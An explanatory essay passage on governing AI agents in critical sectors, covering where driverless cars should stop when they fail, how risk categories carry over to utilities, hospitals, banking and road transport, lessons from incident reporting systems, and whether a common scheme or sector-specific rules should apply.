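A driverless car that can't continue should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", but the term is vague about where the car should be. Stanford CIS (2022) published a proposal to rank the possibilities, from stopping in an active lane to a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder, a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department. Futurism's *Pump the Brakes* relays a rider's account of her Waymo stopping in the middle of a lane on a busy toll road in Austin after someone called customer service. She said the remote agent could do little. Her account is the only evidence for the incident.

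In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues for a minimum standard under which a car should arguably lose its level 4 classification, the grade for cars that don't need a person to take over, if it pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not. The regulatory wording may also change. A May 2026 draft amendment to UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is probably more accurate because it implies only that the risk is reduced, not that it is minimal.

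The danger grows when many cars stop together, as some did during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that an earthquake or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stopped in the road. New rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* require driverless cars to stay out of an area closed for a public safety incident. Any car already inside must leave, so one that stopped and stayed there would break the rules.

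Robotaxis show the opposite pattern to banking. Stopping one car can be dangerous, but withdrawing the freeway service is safe because passengers can take a slower road. A water utility cannot safely suspend service on a hot evening because its customers have no comparable alternative.

### The five categories, sector by sector

The table judges the remedies for each category, since the risks themselves exist almost everywhere.

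| Category | Power and water | Hospitals | Banking | Road transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Carries over with changes: old equipment can't check who is asking | Carries over with changes: staff need emergency access to records | Carries over | Does not carry over to driving: a lane can't check a credential |
| Design and configuration | Carries over with changes: updates may have to wait for a shutdown | Carries over with changes: the regulator may have to clear updates | Carries over, but removing an update can make things worse | Carries over with changes: a faulty update affects the whole fleet |
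| Behaviour | Carries over with changes: the safe response depends on the process | Carries over with changes: it depends on the treatment | Carries over for single payments | Carries over with changes: the car needs a safe place to stop |
| Structural | Carries over with changes: errors also spread through water or power | Carries over with changes: a delay in one department can harm patients in another | Carries over with changes: errors spread to other firms through the market | Carries over with changes: stopped cars block each other |
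| Accountability | Carries over with changes: logs need plant data, which may be secret | Carries over with changes: logs contain patients' data | Carries over | Carries over with changes: investigators need data from the car |

Privilege in road transport is the only category that clearly fails to carry over. The agencies recommend cryptographic signatures for authorised commands, but a police officer directing traffic by hand can't attach one to a gesture. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in which one of its cars obeyed an officer's directions and then the officer was briefly hidden from view. Narrower permissions for the car's software would not have helped, because the car needs control of its steering and brakes whether or not it obeys an officer. Privilege remedies still apply to the computers that support the fleet, such as those used by remote assistants.

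Banking needs the fewest changes, which is unsurprising given the agencies' examples. Waterworks and power grids need changes in every row, even though the agencies named critical infrastructure operators among their intended readers. A utility should therefore use the categories to find risks but check each remedy against the five properties before adopting it.

### How nine industries report incidents

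A hospital that finds a fault in an AI agent could warn a water utility that uses the same product, but only if the two can share reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

They found that a single reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability. People who expect a fine are reluctant to volunteer their mistakes, so an industry may need a voluntary system for learning and a compulsory one for serious harm. Aviation has both. Airlines must report certain accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while staff can report lesser problems to a separate system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and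 the FAA generally can't use them for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

Most of the incidents available to learn from are near-misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a reporting scheme limited to serious harm would have missed nearly all of them.

Copying aviation's design does not guarantee the same result. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. The FAA, by contrast, involved the industry from the start, and some of its other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions as partners. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would take part as readily as airlines, because those developers compete fiercely and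 have been reluctant to share technical details.

Compulsory reporting can work better, but companies exploit loose definitions. When state laws exempted encrypted data from breach reporting, companies did not report thefts even when the attacker had also taken the key. States that closed this gap had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. The word "irreversible" in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident could create a similar gap.

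No single group sees every incident. An estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, but through at least eleven reporting systems. Air traffic staff contributed 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. Knowledge of an AI failure at a waterworks would be similarly scattered.

These lessons come from case studies and a literature review, so they can't show which feature made a system succeed. The review is also about general-purpose AI, such as LLMs, and leaves out attacks on AI systems. It is still better evidence than intuition about what a new scheme should avoid.

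### Large and small operators

A small company may be unable to afford a remedy that a large one can easily pay for. Suppose a proper check of an AI product takes 300 hours of specialist work at $100 an hour, whatever the size of the buyer. The $30,000 total comes to one cent per customer for a utility with three million customers, but $10 per customer for a utility with 3,000. If 20 utilities of the smaller size split the cost of one check, each pays $1,500, or 50 cents per customer.

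Small operators also see too few failures to learn from. If a fault occurs once every 50 years at a typical plant, a utility with one plant may never see it. Utilities that pooled reports from 200 plants would see about four cases a year.

Participants in a workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said such gaps strongly influence how operators adopt AI and manage its risks. The workshop's 2024 report recommends helping poorer operators with money, training data and staff. It also suggests that operators help each other more, for example by lending staff in an emergency or vetting products together. The published summary gives no figures, so it is better evidence that these gaps matter than of how much they matter.

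Large operators struggle instead to decide who is responsible for AI risk. One participant described it as a "hot potato" that senior executives pass to each other. The report recommends that companies name an owner. It also notes that there were established channels for sharing information about cyberattacks but none for AI at the time, and suggests a central body to analyse AI safety and security across all sectors.

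### One scheme or several

NIST's planned profile shows why a common scheme could be useful. Sheh and Stanley want it to help operators state their requirements in terms that developers and suppliers can act on. This would help because many sectors buy agents built on the same few LLMs. If a hospital and a waterworks use different words for the same permission, a supplier may fix a problem with it for one and overlook the other. A small utility could also adopt a common checklist that it could not afford to write itself.

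A shared vocabulary also helps organisations that work in several sectors. A hospital might use one agent to order drugs, pay suppliers and adjust the ventilation in its operating theatres. If each activity had separate rules, three regulators could each examine part of the agent without any of them examining all of it.

The case for sector-specific rules is that a common profile can't contain the engineering knowledge of every sector. The profile is meant to address fail-safe operation, among other requirements. Every sector can agree that a system should fail safely, but no one can apply that requirement until someone decides what it means for a blood-pressure drug, a payment network or a car in the fast lane. The profile need not treat every operator alike, since Sheh and Stanley plan to account for old equipment, scattered sites and operators' resources.

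Sector regulators also have powers that voluntary guidance lacks. The DMV restricted Waymo's permit five days after the incident on Interstate 280. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require audited safety management, monitoring after deployment and a data recorder in each vehicle. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. That test suits cars but would be hard to apply to software that balances a power grid faster than any person could.

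There is a stronger case for a common scheme that covers causes and records, with sector rules for limits and responses. Every sector could use the same terms for an agent's permissions, its model version and the kind of limit it exceeded. Sector regulators would decide which physical values are dangerous, what the equipment should do when the AI fails, and how quickly an operator must report. A small utility could then reuse most of its paperwork from others, leaving its engineers more time to work on the risks of its own equipment.

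Incident reports could follow the same division. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of events such as railroad accidents and chemical spills and forwards each to the responsible agency. A similar centre for AI could collect the details common to incidents at a waterworks, a bank and a taxi company, and check whether the same faulty product was involved in all three. The water regulator would still set the tank level below which a utility must report.
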